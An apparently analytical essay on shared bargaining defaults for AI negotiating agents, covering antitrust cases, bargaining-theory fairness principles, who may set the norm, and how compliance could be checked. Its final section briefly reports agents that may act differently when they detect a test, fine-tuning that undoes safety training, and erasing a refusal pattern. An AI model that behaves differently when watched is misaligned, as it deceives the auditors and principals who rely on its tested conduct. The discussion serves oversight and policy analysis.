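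Developers can't avoid Article 101 just by letting customers override a default. In *Eturas*, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it was capping online discounts at 3 per cent, though agencies could still give larger discounts by taking extra technical steps. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies which knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Competing sellers could face the same presumption if a marketplace announced a common bargaining default to them.

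### From a message format to a fixed price

The legal risk depends mostly on how much of the final deal the agreement determines.

| What developers agree on | Example | Likely treatment in the United States | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | Every offer states the hours, the price and an expiry time | Rule of reason, low risk | Normally lawful if open and voluntary |
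| Deadlines and a fallback | After three rounds without movement, each agent gets the hours the other did not claim | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Low risk if optional and unrelated to price |
| Division principle | Every agent proposes the Nash split | Rule of reason at best, illegal per se at worst | Possibly a restriction by object |
| Price | No agent sells an hour of computing for less than $2 | Illegal per se, and possibly a crime | Restriction by object |

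Courts don't appear to have ruled on a bargaining default for AI agents, so the entries for fallbacks and division principles are estimates based on older cases.

A message format leaves every agent free to offer and refuse what it likes. Developers could also cite the failed deals that a fixed format prevented in Albayaydh and Zhao's test. The format could still raise competition concerns if it let sellers see each other's private offers or kept a competitor out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable.

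Deadlines for replying to an offer seem nearly as safe, but time limits that affect what a buyer pays are riskier. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers short-term credit. The Court treated credit as part of the price and held the agreement illegal per se. An agreement that agents must always demand payment within ten days could be illegal for the same reason.

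*Paramount Famous Lasky v. United States* (1930) is directly relevant to fallbacks. In the 1920s, ten companies that distributed about 60 per cent of American films agreed to supply cinemas only on a standard contract, which sent disputes to arbitration. A cinema that defied an award could lose its films from all ten. The Supreme Court accepted that arbitration might suit the industry, but found the agreement unlawful because the distributors had imposed the procedure together and backed it with a joint threat.

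A fallback for agents would be much easier to defend if a principal could decline it before talks began and leave for another counterpart at any point. Suppose the fallback splits the difference between final proposals, and a buyer offers 41 while the seller asks for 99. If the buyer could not leave, they would have to pay 70, even if another seller would have accepted 45. A fallback that applies only when neither side has gone elsewhere avoids this problem.

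A division principle raises the risk sharply because it determines how much each side gets. Intending to help buyers would not be enough to make such an agreement legal. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had agreed on maximum fees, and the Court held the agreement illegal per se despite their argument that it kept costs down. The risk is lower where no rivals are selling anything. If A and B are two teams sharing a university's computer, a common principle affects no market price. Developers could therefore limit an agreement to uses such as scheduling and shared resources, but it would then not cover most commercial negotiations.

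An agreement to refuse to deal with tough agents would be hard to defend even without a division principle, because courts can treat it as a boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal and said that unlawful copying would not have justified it. This is a problem for supporters of a shared default, which needs such refusals to survive competition. A developer can still decide on its own that its agents will refuse bad offers, but it takes a legal risk if it promises competitors that they will.

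### The protection already available

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint work limited protection. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that file a notice with the government pay only actual damages if they lose. Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety collaborations could qualify. Developers could probably use the Act for a joint tournament that tests how their agents bargain with each other. The Act would not help them much if they then agreed to ship only the winning rule, because it does not cover every restriction that partners might want to put on their products. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them.

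Until December 2024, companies could also consult the guidelines on collaborations among competitors that the two federal agencies issued in April 2000. As Pillsbury, a law firm, explains, these included "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. The main zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, so an agreement among the leading developers would probably not have qualified. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them out of date. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

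Developers can also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay matters less for a bargaining default, which is much less urgent. But a letter would not stop customers or states from suing, and the department can change its position, as it did in 2020 when it revised the advice it had given a large engineering standards body five years earlier.

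Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over exemptions. Miller points to several existing routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Miller seems right about agreements on a message format or an optional fallback. But a developer that wanted a common division principle would be unwise to proceed without a business review letter, and might well not get one.

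### The dispute over slowing down

The closest thing to a test of these questions concerns how fast companies develop AI. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement by senior employees about the pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They accept that each company may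 slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests largely on the companies' public statements. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint cites Amodei's view that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

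Developers could try to coordinate bargaining defaults through announcements instead of a contract. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in federal court need more than evidence that companies behaved alike. If X publishes Rule 1, Y has a good reason to copy it without any agreement, because mismatched agents deadlock. X would have a weaker defense if it announced that it would adopt Rule 1 provided its competitors did the same. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how a price war with its only rival could end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not accepted.

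A ruling in *Buist* would not settle the law on bargaining norms. A joint slowdown is a classic restraint of trade because it reduces what companies produce. A bargaining norm doesn't limit how many agents developers can sell, but it could affect prices in thousands of other markets.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a matching bill in the House. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain AI security risks in good faith. To reduce those risks, companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. They would not need approval, but they would first have to give the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

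A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a coordinated delay that was likely to increase the risks overall. The bill does not let companies use the information-sharing exemption for price-fixing, boycotts or exchanging price information. These exclusions do not apply to the separate exemption for coordinated delays, where the main safeguard is the requirement that a delay be solely for security.

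The bill would do little to help developers agree on a bargaining default. Its six categories of risk cover foreign theft or misuse of AI, weapons, critical infrastructure, loss of human control, self-improving AI, and unauthorised access. Deadlock between commercial agents is not among them. Developers might argue that agents that ration electricity need a common fallback because a deadlock could cause a blackout. Even then, they would have to present the agreement as a limit on how companies use AI and show that it had almost no commercial purpose.

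Supporters have tried other routes through Congress. Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier wording as a House amendment. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Supporters would have to reintroduce any exemption that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

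The administration has been hostile to a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for antitrust protection so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These objections don't rule out narrower cooperation. In 2024, Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, and in April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against foreign rivals that copy their models. Another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

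### The case against an exemption

Critics point out that companies can already do most of what they say they want. Each can slow down, refuse to release a dangerous model or build a less aggressive agent on its own. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all. An exemption would also let them restrain competition through a private agreement that the public has no vote on. The plaintiffs in *Buist* call this a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

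History also supports the critics. The engineers in 1978 claimed to be protecting the public, and a contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to many industries that have set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Large developers have the most influence over a joint standard, which newcomers then have to accept. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to this danger. In bargaining, the largest developers might choose a rule that suits their largest customers.

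Critics also argue that competition makes AI safer, because companies can win customers by being more careful than their rivals. Another contributor to the Chamber's discussion objects to letting enforcers weigh lost competition against safety, arguing that enforcers have no special expertise in safety and that, if safety can justify a restraint, other companies will ask for the same treatment for whatever social aim is popular. Congress might also write an exemption that new technology soon makes obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance fairly easily.

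In November 2026, the Chamber published these views from a group of antitrust experts, whom it did not name individually. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but most thought guidance would be useful. One preferred direct regulation of AI developers and thought they had already shown that they lack the right incentives.

Supporters reply that legal uncertainty stops companies from cooperating even where a court would probably let them. Just Security published the fullest version of this argument, by authors whose institute advised the bill's sponsors. The article cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. A company that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Guidance can't fully remove the legal uncertainty, since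 it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2015, when it exempted companies from antitrust law for sharing information about cyberattacks.

That reply is fairly persuasive for urgent security threats, but much less persuasive for commercial bargaining. Developers have time to ask for a business review letter, most failed deals are not catastrophes, and a rule about who gets what creates obvious opportunities for profit. An exemption broad enough to cover a shared principle for dividing gains would also protect the agreements the critics fear most.

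Torges and Clifton worried about agents whose deadlocks might start wars, and those are a harder case. But such agents would mostly act for governments, which are also the developers' customers. A government that wants its agents to use a particular fallback can require it in its contracts, and developers would then not need to agree on one with their competitors.

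## Who may choose the fairness norm, and which one

A government that writes a fallback rule into its contracts chooses that rule for both sides. Developers who agreed on a shared default for commercial agents would do the same for far more deals. The choice matters because every principle favours some bargainers over others, and theorists have proved that none has every property people might reasonably ask for.

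### What each principle gives up

Theorists compare division principles by their axioms, the properties a principle has in every bargaining problem. Nash and his critics agree that a deal should waste nothing and that parties in identical positions should get identical results. They disagree about three other properties.

One is scale invariance, meaning the split doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's gains. Suppose an analyst records an hour of computing time as worth 1 unit to B instead of 0.5, although nothing about B has changed. The Nash principle still gives B 50 hours, and Kalai-Smorodinsky still gives it 41.2. The egalitarian principle cuts B's share from 66.7 hours to 50, and the utilitarian principle, which gave A everything, now counts every split that wastes nothing as equally good. These last two principles depend on comparing a gain to A with a gain to B.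 Economists usually take scale invariance to rule out such comparisons, as INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* explains.

Another property is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would agree on a deal, and some of the deals they passed over then become impossible, they should still agree on it. Nash argued that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain others, and such a promise only removes those other deals from their options. The Nash principle has this property and Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't, which is why B's limit of 70 hours changes only the Kalai-Smorodinsky split. The limit removes only deals that neither principle would have chosen, but it lowers the best outcome B could hope for.

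The third is monotonicity, which means nobody loses when better deals become available. Suppose a new scheduling tool adds a deal worth 80 units to A and 24 to B, and the agents can split time between it and the old deals.

| Principle | Gains before (A, B) | Gains after (A, B) | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100, 0 | 80, 24 | A |
| Nash | 50, 25 | 80, 24 | B |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58.8, 20.6 | 73.0, 25.5 | Nobody |
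| Egalitarian | 33.3, 33.3 | 34.1, 34.1 | Nobody |

The Nash principle selects the new deal because 80 × 24 is more than 50 × 25. A gains 30 units and B loses one, so B would have a reason to sabotage the tool. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom that prevents this. But under their solution, one party can still lose when the other becomes able to use more hours. If B could use all 100, A's share would fall from 58.8 to 50. Of the four principles, only the egalitarian one never makes anyone worse off when the options improve.

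| Principle | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Partly |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |

No principle, including any proposed in the future, can satisfy every property in the table. Nash proved that only his solution satisfies scale invariance and independence together with the two uncontroversial axioms, and his solution fails monotonicity.

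### The best argument for each

Nash's principle suits agents that can't observe how much a deal matters to each other. An agent needs to know how its counterpart ranks deals and gambles between deals, but nobody has to decide whose gain matters more. The principle is harder to justify as a standard of fairness. Nash described the symmetry axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill, and Kıbrıs explains that Nash meant the rule to describe what rational bargainers would do, so a developer that adopts it as an ideal is using it for another purpose. The rule also gives less to a bargainer who is more averse to risk, and people who badly need a deal are often cautious. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff that the candidate wants to keep high. The Nash tariff is a half if neither side minds risk, but a third if the candidate does. In the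 second case, the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff is 0.38, which is slightly better for the candidate.

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Nash's independence axiom in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985). His own theory minimizes the largest concession any party makes, measured as a fraction of the most that party could have hoped for. With two parties, this normally gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky split. In the computing-time example, each side gives up 41.2 per cent of its best outcome, which is easy to explain to both principals. But parties can easily inflate what they claim they could have hoped for, as B's bluff about its 70-hour limit showed.

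Kalai's 1977 argument for the egalitarian principle, and for related rules that fix the ratio between the parties' gains, concerns deals made in stages. Suppose the 100 hours arrive in two batches of 50, and the agents divide the second batch after settling the first. Under the egalitarian principle, B still gets 66.7 hours. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, B gets 25 hours from the first batch and 23.7 from the second, for a total of 48.7 instead of 41.2, so A and B would have to bargain over how to batch the hours. The Nash split also stays the same in this example, but it changes in others like it. The egalitarian principle's advantage matters for agents that negotiate a contract clause by clause. Samet and Kalai (1985) extended the idea of equal compensation to larger groups in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, and found that, given some weak further axioms, only egalitarian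 solutions are monotonic there too.

Both the egalitarian and the utilitarian principles need a common scale for the two parties' gains. Money is the obvious scale for commercial agents, but it isn't neutral. If a hospital and a hedge fund both want the computing time, the fund can probably pay more per hour, so in money terms it gains more from each hour. The utilitarian principle would then give the fund everything it could use, while the egalitarian principle would give the hospital more hours than the fund.

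Another limitation of all four principles is that they use only the possible payoffs and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem whenever these match, however else the negotiations differ. None of the formulas accounts for who paid for the computer, who promised what last year, or whether the hours will go to cancer research or to advertising. Many people would consider at least one of those facts relevant to a fair split.

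### What a good alternative is worth

Suppose A can get 20 units elsewhere if the talks fail, and B still gets nothing.

| Principle | A's hours with no alternative | A's hours with the alternative | B's hours with A's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58.8 | 62.7 | 37.3 |
| Nash | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 |

The egalitarian principle gives A the fewest hours in both cases, but it also rewards A the most for having a good alternative. It equalises what the two sides gain over walking away, so it first credits A with 20 units and then shares what is left. Each extra unit that A could earn elsewhere brings A two-thirds of an hour under the egalitarian principle, half an hour under Nash, and about a fifth of an hour under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The egalitarian principle therefore only partly protects weak bargainers from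 strong ones.

Large companies usually have more alternatives than the people and small firms they deal with, and a default determines how much they gain from that advantage in each deal. Across a million deals like this one, choosing the egalitarian principle instead of the Nash principle would move 13.3 million hours from A's side to B's. The rule also affects what people do before they bargain. Under the Nash principle, A would be willing to waste up to 10 units on securing an alternative it never intends to use.

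Philosophers have long disagreed about whether each side's alternatives to agreement should count at all. In a 1954 lecture, R. B. Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall. Matthew minds both playing at once less than Luke does, so he loses less if they fail to agree. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew roughly three evenings for every two of Luke's. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to who has the stronger threat isn't a conception of justice at all.

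Agents have to consider alternatives, because a party that can do better elsewhere will leave, but they could treat an alternative only as a minimum. A and B would then split the hours equally unless that gave A less than it could get elsewhere. An alternative worth 20 hours to A would not change the split, and one worth 60 would get A 60 hours instead of the 80 it gets under Nash. When Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had people bargain in a laboratory in the 1980s, their behaviour fitted this rule better than the rule of adding half the remaining gains to the alternative. So a developer that wanted a default people would recognise might not choose any of the four famous principles.

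### Choosing without knowing one's place

Philosophers have tried to make such choices fair by imagining people choosing before they know which position they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average utility, which for a fixed group is the utilitarian answer. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* (Ben_West, 2020) gives a short version of a related theorem. If a group doesn't care which of its two members gets 2 units of utility and which gets 0, a coin toss between those outcomes is as good as either. Each member values the toss the same as getting 1 unit for certain. If both members are indifferent, the group should be too, so giving one member everything is as good as sharing equally.

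Someone who cares about equality can reject the last step, because the toss always leaves one person with nothing (B, in the computing-time example). *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* questions whether the theorem supports utilitarianism if the utility numbers it adds up have no connection to well-being. Johannes Treutlein points out in a comment below Ben_West's post that someone also has to choose a scale for each person's utility before the utilities can be added.

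Rawls used the same device, which he called the veil of ignorance, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought people who didn't know their place in society would refuse to gamble with their lives and would make the worst position as good as possible. A Rawlsian choosing for A and B would pick the egalitarian principle. However, Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and didn't offer a rule for bargaining. Aiming for the best average result is reasonable for someone who makes hundreds of small deals a year, but too risky for someone negotiating a divorce.

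Laboratory experiments give some support to both. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey had groups of students agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew what each would earn. Most groups chose to maximise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose to maximise the minimum. For A and B, a guaranteed minimum of 25 units each would happen to produce the Nash split, and a minimum of 20 would give A 60 hours. In 2023, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in an online harvesting game. The assistant could either raise the group's total or help the worst-off player. Participants who didn't yet know their own position chose to help the worst-off player more often than those who did. The studies offered only those two principles, so they didn't test support for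 a compromise.

### Principles for people who disagree

Harsanyi and Rawls could not agree on a fairness norm, which raises the political question of who may choose one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel explores three ways to do this: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; using the veil of ignorance; and combining people's views through voting or similar methods.

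Shared values probably settle the least about bargaining norms. Most traditions condemn fraud and coercion, but that doesn't settle whether the answer should be 41.2 hours or 50. What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance depends on how they feel about risk. The remaining option is to combine people's views, and the result depends on whose views count and how the question is asked.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, holds that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. Its argument suggests a way to avoid choosing a single fairness principle. A marketplace could draw one at random for each deal, so that no group always loses by the same rule. If it drew equally from Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and the egalitarian principle, B would get 52.6 hours on average.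 Whoever chooses the list of principles would still have a great deal of power, since adding the utilitarian principle would lower B's average to 39.5 hours.

### The possible choosers

Developers are the easiest choice, since they train the agents and can act quickly. Large ones with customers on both sides of many deals may even be fairly impartial. But nobody elected them, and a method for collecting values doesn't fix that by itself. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a paper in which Schuster and Kilov examine three such methods: crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training a model to follow written principles. They argue that none of these makes an output politically legitimate when reasonable people disagree about it morally.

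Letting each principal choose the norm respects an agent's duty of loyalty to its principal, but it brings back the original problem, because A's principal will tend to be convinced by Kalai-Smorodinsky and B's by equal gains. Each principal can also consent only for their own side. Gabriel and Keeling make a similar point about AI generally in *A Matter of Principle*. They object to having AI simply follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because neither approach gives enough guidance when several parties are involved.

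Standards bodies have procedures for hearing objections, and an open, voluntary standard is safer under competition law than a private pact. They are good at settling questions such as what an offer message must contain, but a technical committee has no special authority to decide how much a party should gain from having a strong alternative. Taking part also requires time and travel, so companies with money at stake fill the meetings, as the steel conduit makers did in *Allied Tube*. The EU helps to fund an organisation, ANEC, to represent consumers in standard-setting, which suggests that they would otherwise be absent.

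Legislatures have the authority to choose a fairness norm, and they already set some division rules. By default, California law divides a couple's community property equally when they divorce, though the couple can agree otherwise. In ordinary commerce, legislatures more often set limits, such as a minimum wage or a right to cancel, and let the parties divide what remains. That is probably the better model for agents. A law that imposed the Nash split on every sale would be an extremely complicated form of price control. A law that required agents to disclose their fallback, or barred them from using certain pressure tactics on consumers, would depend far less on lawmakers' philosophical views of fairness. However, legislatures act slowly, and agents bargain across borders.

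The case for involving the public directly is strongest when a rule applies to many people who will never read it. Most people have no opinion about independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they can say whether B should lose out because a new tool made a better deal possible for A. Organisers could put cases like this to a representative group, let its members debate them, and look for a principle that fits their answers.

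### What public input has changed so far

Developers have run several trials of public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool for proposing statements and voting on other people's, and contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. They then trained a small model on each set. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public principles showed less bias on a standard test.

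Anthropic treated this as research and did not apply the public version to its main product. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Participants had also proposed conflicting statements on the question closest to bargaining. One put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Polis is good at finding statements that opposing groups both accept, but a division rule may not be among them.

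OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it tried a more direct method, asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests. The company compared the rankings with what its Model Spec implied and found they mostly agreed. It changed parts of the document where they didn't, and deferred or rejected other suggestions.

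These trials show that companies can collect public views at modest cost and that a few of those views reach real products. They are much weaker evidence that the public would have any power over a bargaining default, because in each case the company chose the questions, set the participants' role and decided what to adopt. Neither trial was designed to collect views on how an agent should divide a gain with someone else's agent, and a company might be less willing to accept the public's answer if it affected what its largest customers paid.

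### Whether the right to override is enough

One could reply that the choice of default norm matters little if principals can switch it off. On this view, anyone who dislikes the egalitarian principle can instruct an agent to use another one, so nobody has imposed it on them.

People rarely switch away from defaults, at least in other settings. Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation reached 86 per cent, compared with 49 per cent among people hired the year before, and many of the new members kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked. In a German experiment with nearly 42,000 households, Ebeling and Lotz found that 7 per cent bought renewable electricity when they had to tick a box for it, and 69 per cent when the box was already ticked. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined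 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found a fairly large average effect, though effects varied widely and some defaults did nothing.

Default bargaining norms seem likely to be among those that people rarely change. Employees can see a pension deduction on their payslips, but a principal may not know that the agent has a division principle, and participants in Project Deal couldn't tell when a weaker model had cost them money. Companies that buy in bulk are more likely to notice, so a default that everyone may override could in practice bind only households and small firms.

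The reply that principals can change the default also undermines the default's purpose. Suppose one principal in ten changes it, and negotiations deadlock whenever exactly one side has done so. Then 18 per cent of negotiations fail. If three in ten change it, 42 per cent fail. A shared default prevents deadlocks only if most people keep it, but its defenders call it legitimate because people can change it, so they can't rely fully on both claims. A fallback has less of this problem, since principals who disagree about fairness can still leave the tie-break switched on.

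Developers could make consent more real by asking principals what they want. Carroll and colleagues found that pension enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when a company required new employees to make a decision than when they had to opt in. At set-up, an agent could ask, for example, whether its principal would rather accept a somewhat worse deal or risk having none. It could not sensibly ask the principal to choose between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Ayres and Gertner argued in 1989 that lawmakers should sometimes set contract defaults against the better-informed party, so that this party has to speak up to change them. For agents, that might mean a default that favours the side with fewer alternatives, and a duty to tell the counterpart about any change. A large buyer could still insist on better terms, but the seller would know that the buyer's agent had departed from the default.

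### The people on the other side

Disclosure helps the counterpart but gives them no say in which rule is used. When A's principal picks a rule, B's principal bears half of the consequences. In most human negotiations this is acceptable because each side has its own representative. It is less acceptable when one side has a much weaker agent, or is a person with no agent, typing replies to a company's agent.

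In a later essay, Gabriel argues that AI operating in certain important social settings must meet a standard of public justification and pay particular attention to its effect on the worst-off. A private sale of a used bicycle probably isn't one of those settings, but negotiations over wages, rents and medical bills might be. Under that standard, a developer whose system negotiates rent would need a reason for its rule that it could give to the tenant as well as the landlord, and its customer's preference would not be enough.

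Public-input trials only partly solve this problem. A representative sample has an advantage over a survey of a developer's customers because it includes both tenants and landlords. But Anthropic's participants were all American, and an agent that follows their principles may bargain with a supplier in Kenya who had no say in them. A legislature has the same limit when the counterpart lives outside its jurisdiction.

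Some of the people affected by a bargain take no part in it. If two hospitals' agents divide a pool of temporary nurses, a split that both hospitals consider fair may move the nurses' shifts to another city. Nash's model includes only two parties and their payoffs, and the later principles extend it only to others who are also bargaining. The nurses would have to rely on employment law, or on a developer that had consulted them.

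## Checking and enforcing a shared default across companies and countries

A developer could consult the nurses, publish a rule that protects them and still ship an agent that ignores the rule. To rely on a shared default, other companies would need a written rule, a test that shows when an agent departs from it, a way for agents to prove which rule they run, and a penalty for breaking it. No existing institution provides all four for bargaining, although engineers have built some of the parts for other purposes.

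### A rule that outsiders can check

Suppose A claims 58.8 of the 100 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle gives A that many if A has nowhere else to get computing time. The Nash principle gives A the same number if A could get 17.6 units elsewhere. An auditor who reads the log without knowing A's alternatives can't tell which of the two A followed, and A's principal has good reason to keep those alternatives private.

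A written division principle would therefore have to specify more than a formula. It would also need to define the scale for measuring gains, what counts as evidence of an alternative, and how far a proposal can differ from the exact answer before it is a breach. The leftover rule needs much less detail because it depends only on what each agent claimed, which anyone with the log can confirm.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), set up in 1996, ran into a similar problem when it standardised the messages exchanged by an earlier generation of software agents. In its contract-net protocol, one agent calls for proposals, others make offers or refuse before a deadline, and the first agent accepts or rejects each offer. FIPA defined a message's meaning partly by the sender's state of mind, so an agent that informed another of a fact had to believe it. The computer scientist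 Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that outsiders couldn't check an agent's beliefs, and so couldn't tell whether it complied. Singh wanted standards to define messages by the public commitments they create.

FIPA's message patterns seem to have lasted better than its theory of meaning. Lorenzoni and colleagues built their exchange around the contract net and added an alternating-offers pattern that they also attribute to FIPA. A bargaining default should therefore define compliance by what others can observe. Other parties can check whether a system followed the rule "accept the leftover hours after three rounds", but not "never claim more than you believe is fair", because that depends on what the system believes.

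### What a model's weights don't show

Nobody can read a model's bargaining rule directly from its weights, because they are billions of numbers and no single one represents the Nash formula. The same model may split computing time evenly but bargain hard over wages, depending on how the principal describes the task.

Researchers can sometimes find a pattern inside a model that is linked to a behaviour. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found one for refusing harmful requests in each of 13 open models, and could largely switch refusal off by erasing it. A principle for dividing gains would probably be harder to find, because researchers would have to show that the model applies the same principle when someone changes the numbers or rewords the task.

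Even a perfect reading of the weights would not reveal the deployer's instructions, such as an order never to settle for less than 55 hours. Further training can also change the weights cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers can screen customers' training data for obviously dangerous material, but they would struggle to screen it for stubborn bargaining, because examples of an agent holding out for two-thirds of the gains look much like ordinary sales coaching.

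### Testing agents against each other

Developers would have to check compliance mostly by observing behaviour. A cross-play test suite would have each new agent negotiate many times with reference agents, some of which follow the rule and some of which break it. The testers would set the payoffs, which would remove the ambiguity over A's 58.8 hours.

Careless breaches are fairly easy to catch. If an agent breaks the rule in 1 per cent of negotiations, 299 tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it breaks the rule once in a thousand negotiations, the same chance takes about 3,000 tests. But compliant agents also make mistakes. If the best of them break the rule 2 per cent of the time, a single breach doesn't show that an agent is non-compliant. Telling a 2 per cent rate from a 3 per cent rate takes about 2,600 negotiations, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either rate for the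 other.

Evasion is a bigger problem than sample size. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce emissions during it. An agent might learn to behave differently during tests without any engineer intending it. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from real conversations much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Testers could send disguised buyers into live marketplaces, like mystery shoppers, but then they wouldn't know the other side's payoffs.

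Testers also have to check how agents bid, not only who wins. Albayaydh and Zhao ran sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder gains by misstating what the item is worth to it. With either of two Llama models as the bidders, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 trials. One model's winning bid matched its true value every time, but the other's did so only once. An audit that checked only who won would have rated the two models the same. Albayaydh and Zhao also warn that upgrading the model behind an agent may change how the agent bargains without anyone noticing. A certificate would therefore have to lapse with each new version of the model.

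An auditor inside the company could do better than an outside tester. With access to the training data, the reward rules and any hidden instructions, the auditor could look for the causes of a departure from the default instead of waiting for one to appear. But an audit of the developer would not cover what deployers and principals add later. Checking that would require inspecting the instructions of thousands of deployers, many of whom would consider them trade secrets.

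### Proving which agent turned up

A certificate for a model is useful to a counterpart only if the counterpart can verify that it is dealing with that model. The usual technical solution is remote attestation. A processor computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the counterpart compares this with the fingerprint of the version that passed the tests. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so attestation would reveal any training done after the tests.

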